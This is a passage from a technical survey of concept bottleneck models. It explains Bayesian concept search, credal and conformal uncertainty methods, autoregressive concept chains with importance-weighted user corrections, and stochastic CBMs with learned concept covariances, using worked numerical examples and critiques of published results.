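The method always accepts a list that predicts the held-out labels better. If a new list lowers the labels' log-likelihood from −50 to −52, the method still accepts it with probability e⁻², or about 14%, which keeps the search from getting stuck. The visited lists approximate the posterior, and the share of them containing a concept estimates the probability that the concept belongs in the model.

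The split is a compromise between two simpler designs. A language model given no data would propose many irrelevant concepts, which would slow the search. If it were given all the data and behaved like a perfect Bayesian reasoner, the acceptance rule would accept every proposal, so no data would remain to correct its mistakes.

Feng and colleagues prove that, for independent examples from one distribution and under some regularity conditions, the search concentrates on the best-predicting concept lists as the sample grows, even if the language model's proposals are poor. The theorem assumes that the search has run long enough to settle, but in the experiments the search made only five passes over each list. The lists are also best only given the language model's answers, which the theorem does not show to be correct.

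One test of BC-LLM used a separate classifier for each of 37 families of CUB birds, and the language model was not told that the labels were bird species. BC-LLM reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for a CBM with CUB's human-annotated attributes and 66.4% for a standard image network with a retrained last layer. The intervals overlap widely (61.4% to 74.7% for BC-LLM), so the ranking is uncertain. On species absent from training, where predictions should be more spread out, BC-LLM's were more spread out than those of the other CBMs but less than the image network's.

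The method also added four concepts from doctors' notes to a hospital's model of readmission after heart failure. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a readmitted patient above one who was not, rose from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 patients, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.70. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sampled lists and "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%. All the published shares are multiples of 1/17 after rounding, so they apparently come from only 17 lists, and small differences between them mean little. Four clinicians gave BC-LLM's concepts an average relevance rating of 2.5 out of 3, and gave the other methods' concepts 2.1 or less.

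Bayesian regression can also help explain a trained network that has no bottleneck. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) fit a linear model from concept scores to the network's logits and treat the weights as the concepts' importance. They estimate an error margin for each concept score, which is wide if the image is ambiguous or the network does not encode the concept. The prior variance of a concept's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its average margin, so a noisy concept needs strong evidence to get a large weight.

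The posterior over the weights is then a normal distribution with a closed form. In a simplified linear setting with one relevant concept, they prove that adding irrelevant concepts makes ordinary regression exponentially less likely to rank the relevant one first, while their estimator still gives it a score of 1 and the others 0.

### Credal concept bottlenecks

A credal set is a set of probability distributions. For a concept that is either present or absent, an interval of probabilities such as 0.55 to 0.75 defines one. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREDENCE, a CBM for text that predicts such intervals. A pretrained language model turns the text into a vector, and five small prediction heads with different settings each output a probability for every concept. The interval for a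 concept runs from the lowest to the highest of its five probabilities.

Suppose CREDENCE's heads give the concept "the service was good" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. The variance across heads, here 0.005, is the model's epistemic uncertainty. If the label predictor gives the concept a weight of 2 for a positive review, the concept adds between 1.1 and 1.5 to that label's score. Summing the lowest contributions of all concepts, and separately the highest, gives exact bounds on the score. CREDENCE still predicts the label from the mean of the heads. The interval from 0.55 to 0.75 is not guaranteed to contain the concept's true probability, and adding heads to these five cannot narrow it.

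The aleatoric uncertainty comes from a separate output that learns to predict how much human annotators disagreed about a concept. It could also be estimated from the heads alone, as the average of p(1 − p), but Mukherjee and colleagues wanted the epistemic and aleatoric signals to come from different parameters so that they could not merge into one. They tested both signals with rank correlations, which equal 1 if ranking the examples by either quantity gives the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The first pair of columns compares the epistemic signal with errors in the predicted label, and the second pair the aleatoric signal with the annotators' disagreement. The ranges cover six language models.

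| Dataset | Epistemic signal and label errors | Best other method | Aleatoric signal and annotators | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.25–0.30 | 0.20 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.36 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.07–0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.12 |
| HateXplain (toxic language) | 0.23–0.29 | 0.20 | 0.40–0.46 | 0.27 |

The epistemic correlations are modest, so disagreement between the heads only weakly predicts errors. The aleatoric correlation on CEBaB is strong, but CREDENCE has a dedicated output trained on the annotators' answers to predict their disagreement. Without that output, the correlation fell from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as the best other method. Training the output without annotator labels gave 0.523. CREDENCE's lead therefore comes mostly from having seen examples of human disagreement in training.

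The target on CEBaB is also narrower than disagreement. It is the share of annotators who answered "unknown" about a concept (food, service, ambiance or noise), and "unknown" made up 52.2% of all answers. If a review never mentions noise, every annotator may agree on "unknown". The aleatoric output was 0.98 for the review "Been there many times.", which mentions none of the four concepts. On this dataset, the output largely identifies concepts that the text does not mention.

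Mukherjee and colleagues propose collecting more training data where the heads disagree and asking a person where the text is ambiguous. On CEBaB, the model was right on 56.6% of clear reviews where the heads disagreed, which supports collecting more data there. But its accuracy was highest, at 85.7%, on ambiguous reviews where the heads agreed, so asking people about those would use their time on the reviews the model is least likely to get wrong.

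They also report that correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy on CEBaB by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 points for those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. These figures are hard to interpret because they say they corrected five concepts per review, but CEBaB has only four, and correcting all four would give the same result whichever uncertainty was used to rank them.

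An annotator's uncertainty about a concept can help predict the label. CUB's annotators marked each attribute as a guess, probable or definite. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, asked three language models to name the species from a list of attributes, with and without these marks. The marks raised the average F1 score by 2 to 8 points in tests with seven to nine species.

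### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and controls how often the set misses the true one. It works with any trained classifier, but it needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. It also needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits an input. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label.

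Suppose a bird classifier has nine calibration photographs, and the scores of their true species, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. To miss the true species at most 20% of the time, set α = 0.2. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, state the general rule: with n calibration examples, the threshold q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the prediction set is

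$$\{\, y : s(x, y) \le q \,\}$$

Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. The set for a new photograph contains every species with a probability of at least 0.40.

| New photograph | Yellow warbler | American goldfinch | Wilson's warbler | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Yellow warbler |
| B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Yellow warbler, American goldfinch |
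| C | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Empty |

The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks, which Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out for concepts in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine others, the score of its true species is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has probability 8/10 of taking one of the first eight places, and so of being no greater than the eighth calibration score. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one has higher calibration scores and therefore larger sets.

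With a 95% target, the set can exclude a species only if there are at least 19 calibration examples. With nine photographs, the threshold would be the tenth of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the set must contain every species. The 95% rate is an average over all photographs, so a method can reach it while missing a rare species most of the time.

### Sets of concepts

A CBM needs prediction sets for its concepts as well as its labels. Qian and colleagues score a whole vector of concept values by its total distance from the predicted probabilities and calibrate a threshold on that distance. They then search for a change to the concept scores, within the threshold, that makes the label predictor output a given label, and include that label in the label set if the search succeeds. The label set is therefore reliable only if the label predictor is correct on the true concepts and the search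 finds such a change whenever one exists.

An alternative is to build one set per concept and combine them. For a yes-or-no concept, the set can contain "present", "absent", both or neither. Bortolotti and colleagues show that the combined set contains all the true values with probability at least 1 − β if the miss rates of the individual sets add up to β. With CUB's 112 concepts and a joint target of 90%, each concept can have a miss rate of only 0.1/112, about 0.09%. A miss rate this low requires at least 1,119 calibration images, and the set for a concept that is hard to see will often contain both values, which is no use to the user.

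COCOCO reduces its concept and label sets using known rules that link concepts to labels. In one task, the model reads two digits and predicts their sum. Suppose the concept set allows 3 or 8 for one digit and only 5 for the other, and the label set contains 13 and 14. The digits can only add up to 8 or 13, so COCOCO keeps the label 13 and the digits 8 and 5.

If both original sets contain the truth and the rules are right, both reduced sets also contain it. So if each original set misses the truth 5% of the time, both reduced sets contain it at least 90% of the time. A standard CBM has no such rules because it learns its label predictor from data, and its guarantee weakens wherever that predictor gives the wrong label for the true concepts.

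### Concept labels from a language model

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a related technique, conformal risk control, to choose which machine-made concept labels to train on. GPT-3 lists candidate concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for them in each image and gives each one it finds a confidence. The method keeps the concepts whose confidence is at least 1 − λ. Three losses measure the quality of the kept set:

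- The discriminability loss is lower if the kept concepts match the image well relative to the concepts of other classes.
- The coverage loss is lower if every candidate concept of the class has a similar concept in the kept set.
- The diversity loss is lower if the kept concepts differ from one another in meaning.

For each loss, the method picks the smallest λ at which the average loss on n calibration images is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where α is the limit for that loss. With α = 0.2 and n = 100, this average must be at most 0.192. The method then uses the largest of the three λ values. If the calibration images and a new image are exchangeable, the expected value of each loss on the new image is at most its limit.

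This guarantee does not ensure that the concept labels are correct. All three losses fall or stay the same as the set grows, so adding a wrong concept never raises them. Limiting these losses prevents the method from keeping too few concepts, and only the detector's confidence filters out false ones. If no λ meets a limit, the method sets λ to 1 and keeps every concept, and the loss may then exceed its limit.

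The published discriminability results are also hard to reconcile with the formula, which defines the loss as 1 minus the ratio of the kept concepts' total match with the image to the total match of all other classes' candidates. With ten classes, similar matches and equally many candidates per class, keeping every concept gives a loss of about 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. Li and Huai report 0.68 on CIFAR-10, under a limit of 0.7. On CUB's 200 classes the same calculation gives about 0.995, so the experiments probably normalised the loss differently. Li and Huai also describe checking the limits on the calibration images, but they had already chosen λ so that those images would satisfy the limits.

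The downstream results do not depend on the guarantee. On CUB, the full method reached 75.5% label accuracy, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM, an earlier method that also uses an object detector. Worst-class accuracy was 25.0%, compared with 20.0%. This improvement came from an extra step that pastes image patches showing rare concepts into other training images. Without that step, the full method's worst-class accuracy was also 20.0%.

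### Exchangeability, and a case where coverage fails

Examples are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are photographs drawn at random without replacement from one collection. Conformal prediction needs the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable together, so that the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among all the scores.

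*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tests the guarantee in practice. Its label predictor learns one prototype per class, a list of 0s and 1s that shows which concepts the class should have. Training pulls each prototype towards the concept scores of its own class and away from those of other classes, and favours prototypes that include few concepts. The model predicts the class whose prototype is nearest to the concept scores, where distance is the sum of the differences over all concepts. In the paper's example with eight concepts, the differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.4. A user can see that the seventh concept contributes most to the distance, because it scored 0.5 and the class should lack it.

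The distance also serves as the nonconformity score, so the prediction set contains every class whose prototype lies within the threshold. An image far from all prototypes gets an empty set, which the paper treats as a rejection. The experiments used a 95% target and compared the prototypes with logistic regression on three datasets: CUB, Derm7pt (skin lesions) and RIVAL10 (ten classes of everyday objects). The paper's "set accuracy" evidently leaves out empty sets, since more than half of the prototype sets on CUB are empty and an empty set cannot contain the true label. The last column is set accuracy multiplied by the share of non-empty sets.

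| Dataset | Label predictor | Set accuracy | Empty sets | Images whose set contains the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Logistic regression | 99.96% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| | Prototypes | 99.92% | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| Derm7pt | Logistic regression | 87.3% | 0% | 87.3% |
| | Prototypes | 94.4% | 0% | 94.4% |
| CUB | Logistic regression | 92.1% | 29.5% | 64.9% |
| | Prototypes | 95.0% | 53.3% | 44.4% |

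On RIVAL10 both predictors come close to the target. On Derm7pt the prototypes also come close, but their sets contain an average of 3.4 of the five diagnoses, compared with 2.2 for logistic regression. On CUB both predictors fall far short, by more than chance could explain if the data were exchangeable. The paper says that its calibration set was held out, but also that accuracy on CUB is much lower on test images than on training images. If the concept predictor had been trained on the calibration images, their distances would be too small and the threshold too strict, which would produce this many empty sets.

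The prototypes' ordinary accuracy on CUB is 76.0%, close to the 76.5% of logistic regression. Randomly corrupting up to half of the concept scores reduced the prototypes' accuracy less than it reduced that of logistic regression. These results are for single predictions and do not depend on the conformal threshold.

Exchangeability also fails if the new photographs come from a different season, camera or hospital than the calibration set, or if the mix of classes changes. In a CBM, the user's actions can also break it. If someone consults the prediction set only for doubtful images, the average rate may not hold for those images. Correcting a concept changes the distances, so the guarantee no longer holds for a threshold computed from uncorrected predictions. Recalibrating could restore the guarantee if the calibration images are corrected by the same procedure the user follows.

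## Autoregressive concept prediction

The methods in the last two sections add uncertainty to the concept predictor, but most of them still predict each concept separately. The autoregressive CBM, introduced by Havasi and colleagues in 2022, is a hard CBM that instead predicts concepts one at a time in a fixed order, with all earlier predictions as input to the next.

### One concept at a time

The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution over K concepts into K factors:

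$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

The first factor depends only on the image, the second on the image and the first concept, and so on. The chain rule assumes nothing about the concepts, and the usual product formula is the special case in which no factor depends on the earlier concepts. A model with flexible enough factors can therefore represent any dependence among binary concepts, including patterns that don't show up in any single pair, such as an odd number of three concepts always being true.

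The autoregressive CBM has one small neural network per concept, with a single hidden layer of 50 units on CUB. Each network receives the output of the shared image network and the values of the earlier concepts.

If the model predicts fur first for the blurred animal from the first section, it gives fur a probability of 0.5. It then gives scales a probability of 0.02 if the animal has fur and 0.96 if it does not.

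| Combination | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fur and scales | 0.5 × 0.02 | 1% |
| Fur only | 0.5 × 0.98 | 49% |
| Scales only | 0.5 × 0.96 | 48% |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.04 | 2% |

The product rule gave each combination 25%. Here the two impossible animals together get 3%.

Training maximises the log-likelihood of the annotated concepts, which is a sum with one term per concept:

$$\log p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

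If the animal in the photograph has scales and no fur, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.96 = 0.73, compared with 1.39 for two independent scores of 0.5. Each term conditions on the annotated values of the earlier concepts, not the model's own predictions, so all K terms can be computed at once.

At test time there are no annotations, so the model has to sample. It draws a value for fur, feeds that value into the network for scales, draws a value for scales, and continues to the end of the list. Havasi and colleagues draw 200 such combinations per input, run the label predictor on each and average the outputs.

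The design comes from classifier chains, which Read and colleagues developed around 2010 for assigning several labels to one item. A classifier chain trains one yes-or-no classifier per label and gives each classifier the earlier labels as extra input. Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier connected the method to the chain rule of probability in 2010. In an autoregressive CBM, the chain's outputs feed a label predictor. A person can also overrule any of these outputs, which raises a problem plain chains do not have.

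### A correction late in the order

Suppose a user confirms that the animal has scales. In the table, the total probability of scales is 0.49, and the probability of scales and fur together is 0.01. The probability of fur should therefore fall from 50% to 0.01/0.49, or about 2%.

Setting scales to 1 during sampling does not achieve this, because the model has already drawn fur by the time it reaches scales. Half of the samples would still have fur, and for those the label predictor would receive an animal with both fur and scales. If the user had confirmed fur instead, setting its value would be enough, since every sample would start with fur and then draw scales with probability 0.02. Fixing values is exact only when the corrected concepts come first in the order.

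Havasi and colleagues repair this with importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and then reweights the draws to match the right one. They fix the corrected concepts, sample the others as usual, and give each sample m the weight

$$w_m = \prod_{k \in I} p\big(\hat c_k \mid x, c^{(m)}_1, \dots, c^{(m)}_{k-1}\big)$$

where I is the set of corrected concepts and ĉ_k is the value the user entered. The label prediction is then a weighted average:

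$$p(y \mid x, \hat c_I) \approx \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p(y \mid c^{(m)})}{\sum_m w_m}$$

In the example, samples with fur get the weight 0.02 and samples without fur get 0.96. Both kinds are equally common, so fur's share of the total weight is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.96), or 2%, as the table requires. The weights work because each one is the model's own probability for a combination divided by how often fixing scales produces it. For "fur and scales", this is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The average weight, 0.49, estimates how probable the correction was before the user made it.

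### How many samples still count

Unequal weights waste samples, and the usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It equals the number of samples if all weights are equal and 1 if one sample has all the weight. For 200 samples, 100 with weight 0.02 and 100 with weight 0.96, it is 98²/92.2, or about 104.

The loss of effective sample size compounds with further corrections. If the model has several unrelated pairs of concepts like fur and scales, and the user confirms the second member of each, every pair multiplies the effective sample size by about 0.52.

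| Pairs corrected | Approximate effective sample size, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 104 |
| 2 | 54 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 |

With ten pairs, the most probable combination of the ten earlier concepts has a probability of about 81% after the corrections. But each sample has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching that combination, so in about 82% of runs, none of the 200 samples match it.

A single correction can also cause trouble if it contradicts a confident mistake. If the model wrongly gives fur a probability of 99%, confirming scales should lower this to 67%. But among 200 samples, only two on average have no fur. In 13% of runs none do, and the estimate for fur rises to 100%. Users mostly intervene where the model is wrong, so this case is not unusual.

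Correcting concepts at the start of the order does not weaken the estimate, because a corrected concept that follows only other corrected concepts contributes the same factor to every weight. If the user corrects every concept, all samples are identical. The estimate is therefore weakest partway through a series of corrections, when the user has corrected many late concepts but early ones remain uncorrected.

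Havasi and colleagues tested this by training a second model with the concepts in reverse order, so that the first corrections fell on the last concepts. Accuracy still rose with corrections on both datasets. On CUB the two models differed slightly at around ten corrected groups, and the difference remained when the number of samples was raised from 200 to 1,000. They suspect that the original order is easier to learn. That may be right, but a shortage of samples could also explain the difference, since in the example above five times as many samples makes up for only two or three corrected pairs.

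### What the experiments found

The first dataset in the 2022 experiments comes from hospital records of 17,289 patients. The model predicts an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds one point for a mild deviation in a vital sign, two for a moderate one and three for a severe one. The records contain no concept labels, so Havasi and colleagues defined 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", with gradual transitions between severity levels to imitate factors missing from the data. The second dataset is CUB with its usual 112 concepts. Both lists contain everything needed to determine the label, so missing concepts cannot explain why a hard CBM does worse than a soft one.

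The concept columns in the table give overall concept accuracy, and λ is the weight on the concept loss in joint training.

| Model | Hospital, concepts | Hospital, label | CUB, concepts | CUB, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential training | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
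| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model has the best concept accuracy on both datasets, and its label accuracy on CUB is within one percentage point of the best soft model's. The joint model with λ = 0.01 shows how severe leakage can be. It predicts the correct species for 82.1% of the photographs but the full concept list correctly for 0.1%.

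Only part of the autoregressive model's 33-point lead over the soft independent model on CUB comes from the chain. The hard CBM and the soft independent CBM train their concept predictors on the same objective, so they should predict concepts equally well. They do on the hospital data, but on CUB the hard model is 20 points ahead. A likely reason is that the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data, while the soft models followed the original recipe of 60. The hard models also use a two-layer label predictor on CUB, while the soft ones use a linear one. The comparison between the two hard models is cleaner. There the chain adds 13.4 points of overall concept accuracy and 2.2 points of label accuracy, although the autoregressive model had 50 additional passes of pretraining.

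CUB also suits a chain unusually well because each species has one concept profile, so a few early concepts largely determine the rest. The model's overall concept accuracy (81.4%) and label accuracy (81.7%) are nearly equal, as one would expect if the chain in effect picks a species and outputs its profile. The gain could be smaller on a dataset where concepts are labelled for each photograph.

The soft models trained sequentially or jointly quickly lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. They still mispredicted labels after receiving every true concept, because the corrections removed the leaked information. The independent soft model and both hard models improved, and the autoregressive hard model did best on both datasets.

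Vandenhirtz and colleagues later retested the autoregressive CBM with a smaller image network and ten training runs per model. Its label accuracy was higher than a hard CBM's on CUB (69.2% vs. 67.7%) and on synthetic data with built-in concept correlations (59.6% vs. 58.4%), but lower on CIFAR-10 (68.9% vs. 69.7%), where CLIP supplied the concept labels. Average accuracy on individual concepts differed by less than one point on all three datasets. This average does not measure which concepts are predicted together, which is mainly what the autoregressive chain changes.

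### The price of a chain

The chain rule holds for every concept order, so in theory the order does not matter. In practice, each network has to learn its factor from limited data, and some orders give factors that are easier to learn. Havasi and colleagues leave the search for good orders to future work. The order also determines which corrections need weights.

Errors can also propagate along the chain. During training, each network receives the true values of the earlier concepts, but at test time it receives sampled values, some of which are wrong. On CUB, a single wrong value may produce a combination that matches none of the 200 species and that the later networks were never trained on.

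The label predictor has a related weakness because it never learns to handle the concept predictor's typical mistakes. Training it together with the chain would require sampling concepts one at a time at every training step, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained it separately on true concepts, as in the 2022 experiments. It performs well once a user has corrected most of the concepts.

On CIFAR-100, with 892 concepts labelled by CLIP, the accuracy of their autoregressive model dipped as more concepts were corrected. They attribute this to a mismatch between the separately trained parts. They also cut the number of samples to ten in that experiment to save memory. If the cut applied to the autoregressive model, collapsing importance weights could produce a similar dip.

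The chain's best-known drawback is the time it takes. Vandenhirtz and colleagues timed one pass over CUB for each model and report the times relative to a hard CBM's pass over the test set.

| Model | Training pass | Test pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 5× | 1× |
| CEM | 5× | 1× |
| Autoregressive CBM | 5× | 15× |
| SCBM, both versions | 5× | 1× |

Training is no slower in this comparison because the annotated concepts let all 112 networks run at once, but at test time the networks must run one after another. An SCBM also draws samples, but it draws all the logits together. The comparison does not include ProbCBM or the energy-based CBM.

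The factor of 15 depends on the size of the image network, which runs only once per photograph however many samples are drawn, so a larger network should lower the ratio. Havasi and colleagues found that the autoregressive model trained more slowly than the hard CBM, taking 83 seconds per pass on CUB compared with 51. On the hospital data, where the base network is tiny, a pass took 173 seconds compared with 27.

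### From a fixed order to any order

Masked diffusion models avoid a fixed prediction order. During training, they hide a random subset of the variables and learn to predict them from the rest. To generate a sample, they start with every variable hidden and reveal values step by step. *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) describes the close link between these models and any-order autoregressive models, which predict the remaining variables from any known subset. Many samplers reveal several variables per step and treat them as independent, which makes sampling faster but less exact.

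*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary autoregressive chain is a poor fit when the training data have labels but no concept annotations. Training then needs the total probability of all concept combinations that lead to the right label, which is hard to compute for a chain. The paper's model predicts the concepts with masked diffusion and computes the label from them with a known program, such as a shortest-path algorithm. Each diffusion step treats the concepts as independent, so existing methods for computing the sum still apply, but the full sequence of steps can express dependence between concepts.

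On one digit task, which they chose because labels alone cannot identify the concepts, the two versions of their model got 71% and 79% of the concepts right, compared with about 43% for every competitor. On dashcam images, the model's concept F1 score was 18.5, compared with 10.4 for a predictor that assumes independence and 19.3 for BEARS, an ensemble of such predictors.

In a CBM, this would be useful mainly for interventions. A confirmed concept could start out revealed, wherever it stands in the list, and the model would predict the others from it without importance weights. van Krieken and colleagues did not test user corrections. A network trained on all subsets is also not guaranteed to make predictions that agree with one another, so correcting fur first and scales second could give a slightly different result from the reverse order.

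Another line of work replaces the chain with a graph, in which each concept depends only on its parents. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) distinguishes such models, whose causal graph is either given or learned, from the autoregressive CBM. The CREAM model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes a graph over the concepts as given and applies a softmax within each group of mutually exclusive concepts. Fur and scales would then share a total probability of 1 by construction, so the model would not have to learn from data that they exclude each other. However, someone has to supply the right graph.

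### Language models around the bottleneck

Language models are also autoregressive, generating text one token at a time, but recent CBMs mostly use them to predict labels rather than concepts. *Chat-CBM* (2025) passes the named concepts to a frozen language model, which selects the most probable label. Because the concepts are given as words, a user can correct a concept's value, remove a concept or add a new one at test time.

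In *Concept-Grounded Reasoning with Prompt-Driven Localization for Interpretable Structured Report Generation* (2026), a multimodal language model writes a medical report that ends with a diagnosis. Like the label predictor of an autoregressive CBM, it trains on true concepts and uses predicted ones at test time. But it also receives image features, so the diagnosis can use information that bypasses the concepts.

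*CBVLM* (2025) uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model to predict the concepts and then give a diagnosis based on them, with no training and only a few annotated examples. It outperformed trained CBMs on four medical datasets. However, it lacks the autoregressive CBM's conditional probabilities fitted to annotated concepts, which allow a correction to one concept to update the others, such as re-estimating how likely fur is once someone has confirmed scales.

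## Learning a covariance between concepts

An autoregressive chain can represent any dependence between concepts, but it has to sample them one after another. The stochastic CBM (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues samples them all at once. It gives the concepts' logits a joint normal distribution with a learned covariance, so the logits for "yellow belly" and "yellow crown" can rise and fall together.

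### Two layers of randomness

For an input x, the network outputs a vector of means μ(x), with one entry per concept, and a covariance matrix Σ(x). The model first draws a vector of logits η and then draws each concept from its own logit:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big), \qquad c_k \mid \eta_k \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(\eta_k)\big)$$

The diagonal entries of Σ set how much each logit varies, and the off-diagonal entries set how pairs of logits vary together. Once the logits are known, each concept is an independent coin flip with probability σ(η_k). The concepts depend on each other only because their logits come from the same draw. The probability of a whole combination averages over all possible draws:

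$$p(c \mid x) = \int \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid \eta_k)\ \mathcal{N}\big(\eta;\, \mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big)\, d\eta$$

The stochastic CBM needs the off-diagonal entries to capture dependence between concepts. With a diagonal covariance, the integral splits into a product of K integrals, one per concept, so the concepts are conditionally independent again. A hard CBM could match that model exactly by outputting the average of σ(η_k) as its score for each concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), however, describes the stochastic CBM with a diagonal covariance and gives "Probabilistic CBM" as another name for it.

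### Training on the average of the draws

The integral has no closed form, so training estimates it from M sampled logit vectors. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the estimate:

$$-\log p(c \mid x) \approx -\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p\big(c_k \mid \eta_k^{(m)}\big)\Big)$$

Programs compute this log-sum-exp form by factoring out the largest term before exponentiating. Multiplying the probabilities directly would fail because the product of 112 probabilities of 0.3 is about 10⁻⁵⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

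Suppose the photograph shows an animal with scales and no fur, and the model draws two logit vectors.

| Draw | Logit for fur | Logit for scales | Probability of "scales, no fur" | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.776 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014 | 2% |

The average probability is 0.395, so the loss is −ln 0.395 = 0.93, compared with 1.39 for two independent scores of 0.5. Each draw contributes to the gradient in proportion to its share of the summed probability, so training mostly reinforces the draws that already fit the annotation.

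The loss has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If it averaged the logarithms instead, it would be 2.25 in this example, and the model could not learn any dependence between concepts from it. The logarithm of a combination's probability is a sum of terms that each involve a single logit, so its average does not depend on the correlations between the logits.

### A covariance matrix that is always valid

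A covariance matrix must be positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the logits has a positive variance. Arbitrary network outputs would usually violate this, so the SCBM predicts a lower-triangular matrix L with positive diagonal entries, called the Cholesky factor, and sets Σ = LL^⊤, which is always positive definite.

To sample the logits, the model draws a vector ε of independent standard normal numbers and computes η = μ + Lε, using the same matrix L. All the randomness is in ε, so gradients can flow back through μ and L. If L has rows (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), both logits have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.8. A draw of ε = (1, 0) then puts the logit for fur 1 above its mean and the logit for scales 0.8 below.

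For K concepts, L has K(K + 1)/2 entries, or 6,328 for the CUB bird photographs. An open-source reimplementation, PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.low.encoders.stochastic*, computes them with one linear layer and makes the diagonal positive with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ). It also multiplies the layer's initial weights by 0.01 because the inverse covariance matrix could otherwise explode at the start of training.

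By default, this code returns the average of 200 sampled logit vectors, which is close to μ and retains almost none of the covariance. For example, averaging reduces a logit's standard deviation from 3 to about 0.2. Keeping the dependence between concepts requires turning off the averaging and using the individual samples.

### Hard concepts and the label loss

The SCBM has a hard bottleneck, so the label predictor receives sampled 0/1 values. A coin flip has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the logit usually leaves the outcome as it was. Vandenhirtz and colleagues solve this with the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax method, which works as follows for a yes-or-no concept:

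1. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and add ln(u/(1 − u)) to the logit.
2. Set the concept to 1 if the sum is positive, which happens with probability σ(η).
3. Divide the sum by a temperature and apply the sigmoid, which gives a soft value between 0 and 1.
4. Pass the 0/1 value to the label predictor, but compute the gradient as if it had received the soft value.

In the first section, "primary colour: yellow" had a logit of −1.4. With u = 0.9, the method adds 2.2 to get 0.8, so the concept is sampled as present even though its probability is only about 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the soft value is 0.83 and its slope is 0.28, so the label loss can push the logit up or down. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong because it is the gradient of a different function from the one that made the prediction.

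The label loss is the cross-entropy between the true label and the label predictor's average output over the M sampled combinations. Each combination is sampled in a single draw, so the concept predictor and the label predictor can train together on sampled concepts. The label predictor therefore learns from the concept predictor's typical mistakes, unlike the autoregressive CBM's label predictor, which is trained separately.

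### The penalty on the inverse covariance

The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \lambda_1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \sum_{i \neq j} \big(\Sigma^{-1}\big)_{ij}$$

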